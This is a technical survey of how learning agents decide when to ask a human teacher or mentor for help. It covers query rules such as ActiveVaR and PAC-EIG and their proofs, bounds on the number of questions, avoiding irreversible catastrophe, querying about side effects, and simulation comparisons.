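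The agent has five actions, since it can stay put or move in one of four directions. In the jail they all have the same result, so the teacher picks one at random and the entropy is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a square where the agent is unsure which of two actions is better and knows the others are bad, the entropy is at most about 1 bit. The agent therefore asks what to do in jail. The answer doesn't change its beliefs, so the scores stay the same and it keeps asking about the jail, never learning anything about the lava.

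Asking for whole demonstrations does not help, because a demonstration that starts in jail stays there. Three equally good actions are also enough to create the trap, since they have an entropy of 1.58 bits. Any state in which the task is already over creates it too, if the agent is allowed to ask there.

### Asking at the start of the path

The example for ActiveVaR has two junctions. At the first, one action gains 2 points and the other loses 2, and both lead to the second junction. There, one action gains 10 points and the other loses 10, and either one ends the task. The agent knows these amounts but not which action gains and which loses. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is equally likely to start at either junction.

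From the first junction, the best policy earns 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 points, and from the second it earns 10. The agent's policy earns 0 on average from either, so Bajgar and colleagues give the junctions scores of 11 and 10. If the agent instead commits to one action at each junction, its possible regrets are larger and the VaR scores at level 0.95 are 22 and 20. In both cases, ActiveVaR has the agent ask at the first junction.

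The expected regret shows that this is the wrong choice:

| | Starting at the first junction | Starting at the second junction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 11 | 10 | 10.5 |
| After asking at the first junction | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| After asking at the second junction | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The paper gives the starting average as 6 + 10γ, but its terms add up to 6 + 5γ, which is 10.5. Asking a question at the first junction reduces expected regret by 1 point, and asking at the second reduces it by 9.5.

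A loss that happens at the second junction is attributed to the first. With these rewards, the first junction scores higher than the second whenever the discount factor is above 0.8.

The agent wastes only one question here, because after the first answer the scores are 9 and 10, and it asks at the second junction next. It can waste more on a longer path. If three of the 2-point choices came before the 10-point choice, the agent would ask about all three first, and with a budget of three questions it would never ask about the 10-point choice.

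Bajgar and colleagues describe this as a possible conceptual objection, which ActiveVaR could avoid by counting only the loss from the current choice. They still think ActiveVaR is a strong option and say their simulations confirm it.

### Information about each mistake

The value of information would give the right result at the two junctions, but it takes too much computation. Bajgar and colleagues therefore looked for an alternative that needed less, and began with the information an answer would provide about the agent's regret.

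That idea fails in a simple case. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 points or one of two risky actions, one worth 50 and the other −100. It doesn't know which is which, so picking a risky action is worth −25 on average, and it takes the safe one. Its regret is exactly 50 whichever risky action is the good one. Asking which one is good would therefore tell the agent nothing new about its regret, even though the answer would be worth 50 points.

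PAC-EIG avoids both this problem and the one at the junctions by breaking regret into smaller pieces. The first piece is the immediate regret, which is what the agent loses by its choice in one state if it acts perfectly from then on:

immediate regret(s) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π(s))

V\*(s) is the value of acting as well as possible from state s, and Q\*(s, π(s)) is the value of taking the agent's chosen action first and then acting as well as possible. For an agent that commits to one action at each junction, the immediate regret is 0 or 4 at the first junction and 0 or 20 at the second, so the regret at the first no longer includes losses from a mistake at the second.

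The agent then compares its action with each alternative a separately:

regret against a = max( 0, Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, π(s)) )

For the agent that plays safe, the regret against each gamble is either 0 or 50. The agent doesn't know which, so it now has something to learn.

Lastly, PAC-EIG sorts each of these regrets into one of three categories, using a tolerance ε that the designer chooses:

- "Correct" means that the regret is 0.
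- "Approximately correct" means that it is above 0 but below (1 − γ)ε.
- "Not correct" means that it is (1 − γ)ε or more.

The limit includes the factor 1 − γ because small losses add up. An agent that loses less than (1 − γ)ε at every step loses less than ε in total, so with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 the limit for a single choice is 0.01. The middle category separates the other two. Without it, actions just inside and just outside the limit would fall into different categories, although the teacher would behave almost identically in both cases.

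If E is the full list of categories, with one entry for every state and alternative action, the score of a starting state s is

PAC-EIG(s) = H(E) − expected H(E, given a demonstration from s)

To estimate it, the agent groups its sampled reward functions by the categories they imply and simulates demonstrations from each. It then compares how probable a demonstration is within its own group with how probable it is in the whole sample. While it is still asking questions, the agent follows a policy that takes, in each state, the action most likely to be best.

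A second version takes into account how often the agent visits each state. The total regret of a policy is a weighted sum,

regret = Σₛ ν(s) × immediate regret(s)

where ν(s) is the expected number of visits to s, with later visits counting for less. The weighted version multiplies each regret by ν(s) before sorting it. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and the agent rarely gets to some state, so that ν(s) is 0.005. A 1-point mistake there counts as 0.005 and is approximately correct, but a 100-point mistake counts as 0.5 and is not.

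Once a loss exceeds the limit, its size does not affect its category. For the household robot, PAC-EIG gives 1.585 bits for the snack and 0.074 for the bottle, the same values as information gain about the reward, so the robot asks about the snack first. Widening the tolerance until a wrong snack counts as approximately correct would not change this, because "correct" and "approximately correct" are still different categories. Bajgar and colleagues write that with a large enough ε the agent would ask at the high-stakes junction, but under their three-way definition a perfect answer gives 1 bit at both junctions whatever ε is. The high-stakes junction scores slightly higher only because a fallible teacher is less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake.

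### What "probably approximately correct" means

The "PAC" in the name stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard kind of guarantee in learning theory. A policy is approximately correct if its regret, averaged over starting states, is less than ε, and probably approximately correct if this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = δ = 0.1, the agent must be at least 90 percent sure that its average regret is less than a tenth of a point.

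This condition limits the VaR of the regret at level 1 − δ, so it has the same gap. The household robot can meet the condition and still pour away the bottle unless the designer sets δ below 0.009.

The guarantee is also only as reliable as the agent's starting beliefs and its model of the teacher, because the probability comes from the agent's own reward posterior.

### The proof

The argument has three steps. We can see how strong each one is in a world with |S| = 64 states, |A| = 4 actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1.

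**Some state is bad.** Suppose no policy meets the condition yet. Then the agent's regret is at least ε with probability greater than δ. Under any reward function that makes the regret this large, at least one choice must lose (1 − γ)ε or more, since smaller losses could not add up to ε. The bad choice may be in different states under different reward functions, but there are only |S| states, so at least one of them must contain a bad choice with probability δ/|S| or more, which here is 0.16 percent.

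**The teacher's behaviour there is informative.** In that state, the agent takes the action most likely to be the best, which with four actions has at least a 25 percent chance of being right. One particular alternative has a probability of at least δ / (|S|(|A| − 1)), here 0.05 percent, of being better by (1 − γ)ε or more. If the agent's action is the best, the teacher takes it at least as often as the alternative. If the alternative is better by that margin, the teacher takes it at least e^(β(1−γ)ε) times as often as the agent's action, here 1.02 times. The teacher's behaviour differs between the two cases, so an answer gives the agent some information about which is true.

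Theorem 1 states how much. As long as no policy meets the condition, and δ is at most ½, there is a state in which a question gains at least

g = δ (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / ( 4 |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| )

The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, h, about the categories, and each question is expected to remove at least g of it. So the expected number of questions before the agent meets the condition is at most h/g (Theorem 2).

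There are |S||A|(|A| − 1) categories to settle, counting every action the agent might take in each state and every alternative to it. Each has three possible values, so h is at most log 3 × |S||A|(|A| − 1), using natural logarithms. Putting this into Theorem 2 gives a limit that holds for any starting beliefs:

expected questions ≤ 4 log 3 × |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ |S|² / ( δ (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² )

In the example, the agent starts with at most 1,217 bits of uncertainty, and the theorem guarantees a reduction of about half a billionth of a bit per question. This gives an upper limit of about 2.4 trillion questions, which would take a teacher 75,000 years to answer at one per second. In simulation, the visit-weighted version met the same target on a grid of 100 squares within 50 questions.

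The limit is so high because every step of the proof assumes the worst case, in which the probability of a mistake is spread thinly over all the states and the teacher barely favours the better action. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the limit is tight, and they suggest ways to lower it, such as counting only the states that the agent can reach within about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The limit is too high to help plan how much of a teacher's time to book, but it does establish that learning continues until the agent meets the condition. The agent can't get stuck as it does under the action-entropy rule, because a question in the jail gains nothing and, until the condition is met, a question in some other state always gains something.

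### What the guarantee assumes

The proof applies to a world with finitely many states and actions. The agent must know everything about how this world works except the reward, including the probability of each action's possible outcomes. It must be able to ask its question in any state it chooses. The teacher must be Boltzmann-rational, and the agent must know β. If the agent assumes the wrong β, it updates its beliefs incorrectly and may declare itself reliable when it isn't.

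The theorems above assume finitely many states, so they do not cover most real robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a faster way to approximate the posterior and tests it on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing with continuous states. Both ActiveVaR and information gain about the reward did much better there than asking random questions.

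Multi-step demonstrations are less of a problem because they provide at least as much information as a single answer from any state they pass through. Without further assumptions about the world, however, this doesn't lower the limit.

### Other limits on the number of questions

Several other papers prove how many questions an agent needs to ask. The agents in these papers ask questions to narrow down the reward, and do not weigh how harmful a particular mistake would be.

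Kong and Yang (2022), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, study an agent that first explores without any reward and then asks a teacher whether particular actions are good or bad. They assume that every action is one or the other, and that the teacher answers correctly with a probability of more than ½ + Δ. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most on the order of

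H × dim² / Δ²

where H is the number of steps in the task and dim measures how complicated the reward function might be. For a weighted sum of d features, dim is about d.

The tolerance ε does not appear in this formula because once the agent has correctly labelled every relevant action as good or bad, it has the exact reward and can improve its policy to any tolerance without asking more questions. This result depends on the assumption about the teacher. Δ is 0.3 for someone who is right 80 percent of the time but 0.03 for someone who is right 53 percent of the time, which makes the limit a hundred times higher. Kong and Yang's agent also chooses all its questions before it gets any answers, so a person can answer them all in one sitting. In a small simulation, it needed about 70 questions to reach a level that took about 200 random ones.

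In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask people to compare the overall results of different ways of allocating donor hearts, described by d measures such as deaths on the waiting list. If a person's preferences are a weighted sum of these measures, any method needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons to find the weights to within an error of ε, even if the person never makes a mistake. This is because the number of distinguishable sets of weights grows exponentially with d, while each answer can only be "first", "second" or "equal". One method, which they prove will find the weights, needs at most roughly the square of this minimum, and a faster variant took about 40 questions per person in their study.

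These numbers depend on the weighted sum. Zilberstein and colleagues also consider the case where the agent knows only that more of each measure is never worse. Finding the best outcome for just two people with such preferences can take information that grows exponentially with d. Any method said to learn human values from a few dozen answers therefore relies on an assumption about the form of those values.

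In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) prove limits on regret for an agent that learns from comparisons of whole behaviours. The agent selects its questions in batches, so several people can answer at once.

The most recent result concerns rewards that have to work in new environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses the environment in which the teacher performs the task, for example by changing the friction of an object or the condition of a road. The agent first goes through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. From then on, it picks the environment from which it can learn the most beyond what it already knows.

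In this setting information and risk largely coincide. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the regret in any of the environments is at most

(information left to gain in that environment) × (an error term that is the same for all of them)

The environment that can reveal the most is therefore also the one with the highest upper bound on the agent's regret. As the number of demonstrations n grows, the worst regret across all the available environments falls roughly as 1/n, however many environments there are. In an environment outside the available set, some regret may remain no matter how many demonstrations the agent collects, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward.

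The proof covers small, finite worlds in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It still holds if the value of β is wrong, but with an extra error that grows with how far the teacher falls short of the best behaviour. The first phase is its weak point, because the required length depends on the true reward and so can't be calculated in advance. In simulations with varied environments, the agent did better when it skipped that phase.

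Some of those simulations used mazes, and the agent often chose ones in which walls cut off every goal. The teacher then wandered at random, much as in the jail. Unlike in the jail, the agent did not already know that the teacher would act at random, so it learned from the wandering that all the squares within reach were worth the same.

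## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

The query rules described so far measure harm in points, which an agent can lose and later regain, but some losses are permanent. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives examples from language-model agents with access to tools. A chatbot can correct a wrong answer, but the consequences of a deleted record, a sent message or a payment may persist whatever the agent does next.

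In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. They point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful, and that most algorithms essentially try every behaviour and keep what works. They ask whether an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking for help and still become self-sufficient over time.

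### Multiplying the chances

At each step the agent sees an input, such as a patient's test results, and either acts or asks a mentor. The mentor is a teacher who shows what they would do in the present case, and the agent then does the same. The payoff μ of a step is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, provided that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all T steps:

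survival = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Learning theory more often adds payoffs than multiplies them. If the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, an agent that takes a 0.1 percent risk at each of 1,000 steps scores 999 out of 1,000, but its chance of surviving all of them is only about 37 percent (0.999^1000). An agent that is safe for 999 steps and certain to cause a catastrophe at the last one also scores 999, but has no chance of surviving. To survive 1,000 steps with 99 percent probability, an agent must keep its average risk to about 1 in 100,000 per step. For a million steps, the limit is about 1 in 100 million.

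Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to fall to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. This is stricter than the usual goal in this field, which only requires the average regret per step to vanish and so still allows any number of mistakes in total.

The agent learns only from the mentor. It never observes the payoffs, because in real life we see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

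### When occasional questions are not enough

An answer is useful beyond the case at hand only if it carries over to similar cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that it does, and call this local generalization. For any two inputs x and x′,

| μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′) | ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

where L is a constant. If L is 1, copying what the mentor did in a case at distance 0.01 adds at most one percentage point of risk.

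Even with this assumption, any agent whose questions become rare provably has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would be certain to avoid one.

To build such a case, they let the inputs be random numbers between 0 and 1 and cut that range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies independently from section to section, so an answer in one gives no information about the others. Suppose that L is 1 and the agent faces 10,000 sections over a million steps and can ask 1,000 questions. The wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of surviving all of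 those wrong guesses is about 1 in 77,000.

### Asking about unfamiliar cases

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each input. Rules of the form "treat the patient if the reading is above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off treats the lower of two readings but not the higher. In the counterexample, the number of independent sections grows with T, so the VC dimension has no limit.

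A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small range. If an adversary can pick every input exactly, the proof relies instead on a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even cut-off rules on a continuous scale fail to meet. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against such an adversary, but they show that the problem can be solved for some classes without a finite Littlestone dimension.

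Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm meets both goals. The agent keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight, and at every step it does the following:

1. Pick a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and see which action it proposes.
2. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor anyway, and reduce the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
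3. Look through the earlier cases in which the agent asked because the input was unfamiliar and the mentor took the proposed action. If even the nearest of them is further away than a set threshold, ask the mentor and record the answer.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

If a surgical robot proposes to cut, only earlier cases in which the surgeon cut count as precedents. A nearly identical case in which the surgeon decided not to cut doesn't make the present one familiar.

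The weights limit how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's, and the distance check limits how much each difference can cost, to L times the threshold. A lower threshold makes mistakes cheaper but requires more questions. With the best balance that Plaut and colleagues found, and leaving out constants,

regret ≤ (d L / σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ( (d/σ) log T + Dⁿ )

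Here d is the dimension of the policy class, n is the number of features that describe an input, D is the greatest distance between any two inputs, and σ measures how evenly the inputs are spread. (When an adversary picks the inputs, σ drops out.)

These limits fall slowly. With a million steps and one feature, the power of T is 0.01 in the first line and 100,000 in the second. With ten features, they are 0.52 and about 720,000, and the agent would need to take 10²¹ steps for the first to fall to 0.1. The theorem shows that an agent can in principle become both safe and independent, but it guarantees little within any realistic period when the agent has more than a few features.

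### Surviving and doing the job

An agent can often avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. Plaut and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with the open problem of whether an agent could avoid catastrophe and still earn a high reward when some moves are irreversible and nobody resets it to its starting point.

When mistakes cannot be undone, no agent can guarantee high reward without help or further assumptions. Suppose that one of two doors leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them. The agent risks permanent low reward if it tries a door, and may miss the high reward if it ignores one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and proves that a mentor and local generalization are enough to solve it, under the same conditions on the policy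 class.

The 2025 paper measures regret more strictly than much of the earlier work. Some researchers compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position, so an agent that has gone through the wrong door counts as successful because nothing it does there matters. In the 2025 paper, the mentor and the agent start from the same place and each follows its own path, so the wrong door adds to the agent's regret at every later step.

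The proof starts with any learning algorithm that works when mistakes are harmless and the right answer is always given afterward. It adapts the algorithm to learn from occasional answers, then adds the check for unfamiliar cases. The last stage of the proof limits how much reward the agent can lose, without changing the agent. Because the agent never sees the payoffs, its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. "Catastrophe" can therefore mean any lasting departure from the situations the mentor would have reached, and an agent that rarely departs from them can't lose much reward. If its excess risk adds up to 1 percent over 10,000 steps worth at most 1 point each, it ends up at most about 100 points behind the mentor.

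Earlier guarantees of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy in 2019, covered only worlds with finitely many states, where an agent with enough time can ask about every state. The new result by Plaut and colleagues allows infinitely many states. Both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). They describe this rate as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

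### Unfamiliarity without an estimate of harm

Neither version of this agent estimates how much harm a mistake would do. The agent doesn't know L, so it can't convert a distance into a risk. A household robot that used this rule would ask about a new flavour of soup as readily as about an unlabelled bottle, if both were equally far from anything it had asked about before. Unlike agents that use the risk-directed rules, this agent needs no reward posterior and so can't be misled by a bad one, but it uses some of its questions on harmless new situations.

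Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, connect novelty to harm through the agent's predictions. Real rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward could be as low as −L, where L here is a large number chosen by the designer. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the value the agent predicts for its best plan drops to −1 or below.

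Suppose the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L from now on. The value of its best plan is then at most 1 − (L + 1)q, which reaches −1 when q is 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, a 0.2 percent chance of disaster is enough for the agent to call in the mentor. The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn from what mentors do well. It can have several mentors, and Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually matches or outperforms the best of them almost all of the time.

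They also prove that the agent never causes an event of a given kind before a mentor does, if L is large enough for that kind. The required L doubles with every additional bit in the shortest program that recognises the event, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an L of around 10³⁰. The proven limit on how often the agent calls for a mentor grows in proportion to L. The agent also cannot be computed exactly, because it considers every computable world. And since it treats all novelty as dangerous, it may be unable to achieve anything good that no mentor has achieved.

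An agent that relies on ordinary Bayesian beliefs can instead take too much risk. In a small simulation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), agents that began with the mistaken belief that the world was mostly safe kept choosing a high-reward option that contained a trap. An agent that planned for the worst of several possible worlds avoided that option, but had substantially higher regret than the others when the world was fairly safe.

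### Asking which side effects people mind

An agent can list the things its plan would change and ask whether anyone minds, instead of looking for unfamiliar situations. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe a robot that has to turn off a switch across a building. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes mean opening a door or moving boxes that may contain something fragile.

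The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It treats the unsure ones as forbidden until the user says otherwise, so questions only help it find a better route, and its safety doesn't depend on asking good ones.

Many unknown features are not worth asking about. To find the others, the robot first plans as if it were allowed to change everything, and notes which features the best plan would change. It then plans again with changes to some of those features forbidden, notes any new ones, and repeats this until it finds no more. In the example, one of the boxes and one of the doors do not appear in any of these plans, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

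If the robot can ask about only k of the remaining features, it chooses the set of k features with the smallest maximum regret. A set's maximum regret is how much worse the robot could do, given the least favorable answers, by asking about that set instead of another. Suppose the robot can ask about one feature, and a route known to be safe takes 10 minutes, the carpet route takes 2, and the door route takes 6.

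| The robot asks about | Worst case | Time lost against the better question |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet | The carpet is forbidden, but the door was allowed | 10 − 6 = 4 minutes |
| Door | The door is forbidden, but the carpet was allowed | 10 − 2 = 8 minutes |

The robot asks about the carpet, and would do so even if it had good reason to expect a refusal, because maximum regret does not depend on probability. If the chance of a yes were 1 percent for the carpet and 90 percent for the door, asking about the carpet would save about 5 seconds on average, while asking about the door would save 3.6 minutes.

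Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets. It always found the query with the smallest maximum regret, and it took far less time than an exhaustive search as the number of features it could ask about grew. Its advantage over a faster rule of thumb was largest when it could ask about four features and all ten were relevant. When they gave each feature a probability of being allowed and measured expected regret, the method still did better than the rule of thumb unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

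The regret in these calculations is lost time. The robot never estimates how bad it would be to break what is in a box, because it never moves a box without permission. This precaution is sensible when the harm may be irreversible, but it can leave the robot with no permitted plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) presents an algorithm for that case, which asks about the fewest possible side effects before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

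Both methods require the robot to know what its actions will change. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers a robot whose model of the world leaves out the effect of pushing a box across a rug. The robot would dirty the rug without asking, because it has no "rug" feature to ask about. The paper proposes having the robot learn from the user's feedback about the damage, or having somebody rearrange the surroundings, for example by moving the rug.

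### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

A person can also judge a simulated disaster. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method in which the agent learns a model of how the world responds to its actions, uses that model to invent behaviour, and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The agent acts in the real world only once the user is satisfied with what it has learned.

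The ideal would be to choose questions by their value of information, but Reddy and colleagues found this intractable. They use four substitutes, and generate a separate piece of behaviour for each:

- Behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree.
- Behaviour that the reward model rates very highly, in case it is wrong.
- Behaviour that the reward model rates very badly, so that the agent sees enough examples of danger.
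- Behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled so far.

The second kind comes closest to asking for help in situations where a wrong guess would do harm. An agent tries to reach the states its reward model rates highly, including dangerous ones rated highly by mistake.

In a navigation test, the agent trained in one corner of a square and then had to start from the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any while it asked its questions, and the agent never fell into the trap. Agents that asked only about their real experience learned to recognise none of the unsafe states and failed 75 percent of the time. The test strongly favours asking about imagined situations, because the trap was almost out of reach during training. A program also stood in for the user. Reddy and colleagues used random exploration to train the agent's model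 of the world, which may itself be dangerous, although they note that one such model can serve many later tasks.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had people explore instead of letting the agent explore at random. Contractors spent 160 hours steering through three-dimensional arenas while trying to avoid hazards such as a cliff edge, and the agent learned its model of the world from their recordings. One contractor then spent 10 hours rating short clips generated by this model, drawing a curve to show how good each moment was. In the cliff arenas, this method led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining falls were the contractors' own. Removing the recordings with falls made no significant difference to the agent's safety afterwards. The agent also learned a useful part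 of the task, collecting two of three apples on average.

Imagined behaviour is only as informative as the model that generates it. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner using only average predictions can't distinguish a safe crossing from one that sometimes traps the agent permanently, if the averages are the same. It therefore behaves identically in both cases and loses time in at least one of them. If the crossing takes 20 steps of a 100-step task and the risky version traps the agent 10 percent of the time, the losses in the two cases add up to at least 4 steps. Reddy and colleagues' agent plans with average predictions, so it could recognise a trap and still not foresee falling into it.

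### Is the mentor's advice safe to follow?

Plaut and colleagues' guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't ensure safety if the mentor takes risks. If the mentor takes a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe at every step, an agent that matches it over 1,000 steps has no regret relative to the mentor but a 63 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

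Having several mentors doesn't fully solve this. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor inherits the consequences of what the agent and the other mentors did before. A mentor may therefore have to take over in a situation they have never handled, like a careful driver who takes the wheel in the middle of a skid.

Advice may also fail to carry over to a case that looks similar. Suppose a mentor has told the household robot to pour away a bottle of water, and the next bottle looks the same but contains something harmful. If the robot measures similarity by appearance, it would pour without asking. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar objection about X-rays. A spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 millimetres usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk rose sharply above 3 millimetres, local generalization could fail. They answer that a good description of the X-rays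 would then place the two spots far apart.

The agent only needs to find out how far the present case is from the nearest relevant precedent, and doesn't need to know that description. But the proof requires it to measure that distance perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs remains a major open problem. They also prove that some assumption like local generalization is unavoidable, because without it even a simple policy class and well-spread inputs are not enough.

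### Learning without a mentor

In the model, the mentor answers before the agent has to act. Plaut and colleagues have in mind settings where people already work alongside the machine, such as a doctor who oversees an AI surgeon or a backup driver in an autonomous car. Liaw and Plaut (2025) acknowledge in *Learning When Not to Learn* that it may be impractical to give every AI system its own supervisor, and that an agent may have to stay safe by itself until help arrives.

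Their agent can decline to act but can't ask anyone for help. It already has a policy that works well in familiar cases. At each step it either follows that policy, which earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount, or abstains and gets 0. As before, similar inputs have similar results.

The agent draws a boundary around the familiar cases at a distance of ln T, or about 14 when T is a million steps. It always abstains outside this boundary. Within it, the agent divides the space into small cells and tries its policy in each one until it has evidence that acting there does harm. The boundary limits the harm from these trials, because a reward that is positive in the most familiar case can't fall very far within that distance. The agent therefore learns from survivable bad experiences, as a person becomes more careful after food poisoning.

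Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret per step falls to zero if the inputs keep coming from the same distribution. They also prove that some caution of this sort is necessary. If extreme inputs are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have infinite expected regret. If every input is very far from anything familiar, no algorithm can learn without unacceptable losses, so the agent should abstain every time.

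The agent has to know in advance how quickly rewards can change with distance, which Plaut and colleagues' agent did not need to know. Abstaining also has to be safe in every situation, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't safely stop.

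## Comparisons in simulation with artificial teachers

To compare query rules, researchers usually replace the human teacher with a program. They choose a reward function, hide it from the agent, and have the program answer the agent's questions according to it. Because they know the true reward function, they can calculate the agent's regret after every answer. They can also repeat an experiment hundreds of times, since no person has to answer the questions.

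Some artificial teachers always give the better answer. Others follow the Boltzmann-rational or Bradley-Terry formula, so they sometimes make mistakes, mostly when two options are close in value.

### Early tests of ActiveVaR

Brown and colleagues presented ActiveVaR at a robotics conference in 2018. They tested it on random 8-by-8 grids. Each square had 48 numerical features, and the reward was a weighted sum of them. The agent asked for the right action in one square at a time. Its policy improved faster with ActiveVaR than with the policy-entropy rule of Lopes and colleagues.

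In a second test, the agent showed the teacher eight steps of its own behaviour and asked which parts were good and which were bad. The main comparison was with ARC, a method by Cui and Niekum that chooses the behaviour with the largest information gain about the reward. The agent learned more per question with ARC, but each round took 866 seconds, so a person would have had to wait more than 14 minutes between questions. Each round with ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

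That delay came from ARC's calculation of information gain, which requires slow inference over all the ways a teacher might divide the behaviour into good and bad parts. Bajgar and colleagues later compared several rules for choosing which action labels and demonstrations to request, including information gain about the reward, and found that choosing the question took negligible time under all of them. Nearly all the time went into drawing new reward functions from the posterior, which took 5 seconds to 5 minutes per question. Speed is therefore a weaker argument for ActiveVaR than it seemed in 2018, at least for these kinds of question.

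ActiveVaR was only slightly better than random questions in the second test. Brown and colleagues think this was because every square had features and rewards, so the agent could learn something from almost any question. They then built grids with sparse rewards and only a few informative starting points, where ActiveVaR's advantage was much larger. In one grid with a barrier, an agent that asked at random needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as one using ActiveVaR to bring its worst-case loss below 0.01. They designed these grids to bring out the difference, so the figure reflects favourable conditions. It also compares ActiveVaR only with random questions, not with an information rule.

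The table-setting experiments have the same limitation. In one, the robot learned to put a vase in the centre of a table without placing it on any of four other objects. In the other, it learned to put a spoon in a bowl among six distractors. A program gave the demonstrations in both. Over 100 trials, each scored on 200 new arrangements, the robot placed both objects more accurately when it chose arrangements by VaR than when it chose them at random. Its VaR at level 0.95 also stayed above the worst actual placement error and came closer to it with each demonstration. This suggests that VaR could help a robot decide when to stop asking for demonstrations, although the robot's set of possible reward functions included the true preference in these experiments.

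Brown and colleagues also tried ActiveVaR on a simulated three-lane highway, where they gave the demonstrations themselves with a keyboard. As they added demonstrations, the states with the highest VaR shifted towards rarer situations that the demonstrations had not covered. The experiment had no true reward function and no other rule to compare ActiveVaR with, so it illustrates how ActiveVaR behaves but not how well it works.

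### Good behaviour from an inaccurate reward

In 2020, Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with the information-gain rule of Bıyık and colleagues. A simulated user made ten choices, each between two paths, and the researchers repeated each experiment 200 times with different preferences. They measured the error in the learned weights and the error in behaviour, meaning how much worse the learned path was than the best one.

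| Task | Behaviour after ten questions | Correct answers, maximum regret | Correct answers, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | About equal | 94% | 84% |
| Driving, more features | Maximum regret better | 96% | 92% |
| Navigation, 19 features | Maximum regret better | 99% | 99% |

In the simplest driving task, maximum regret gave better behaviour between the second and eighth questions, and information gain was slightly better at the end. Information gain produced more accurate weights, but this did not lead to better driving. With more features, the median error in behaviour under information gain was still about 5 percent after ten questions, while under maximum regret it was close to zero after eight.

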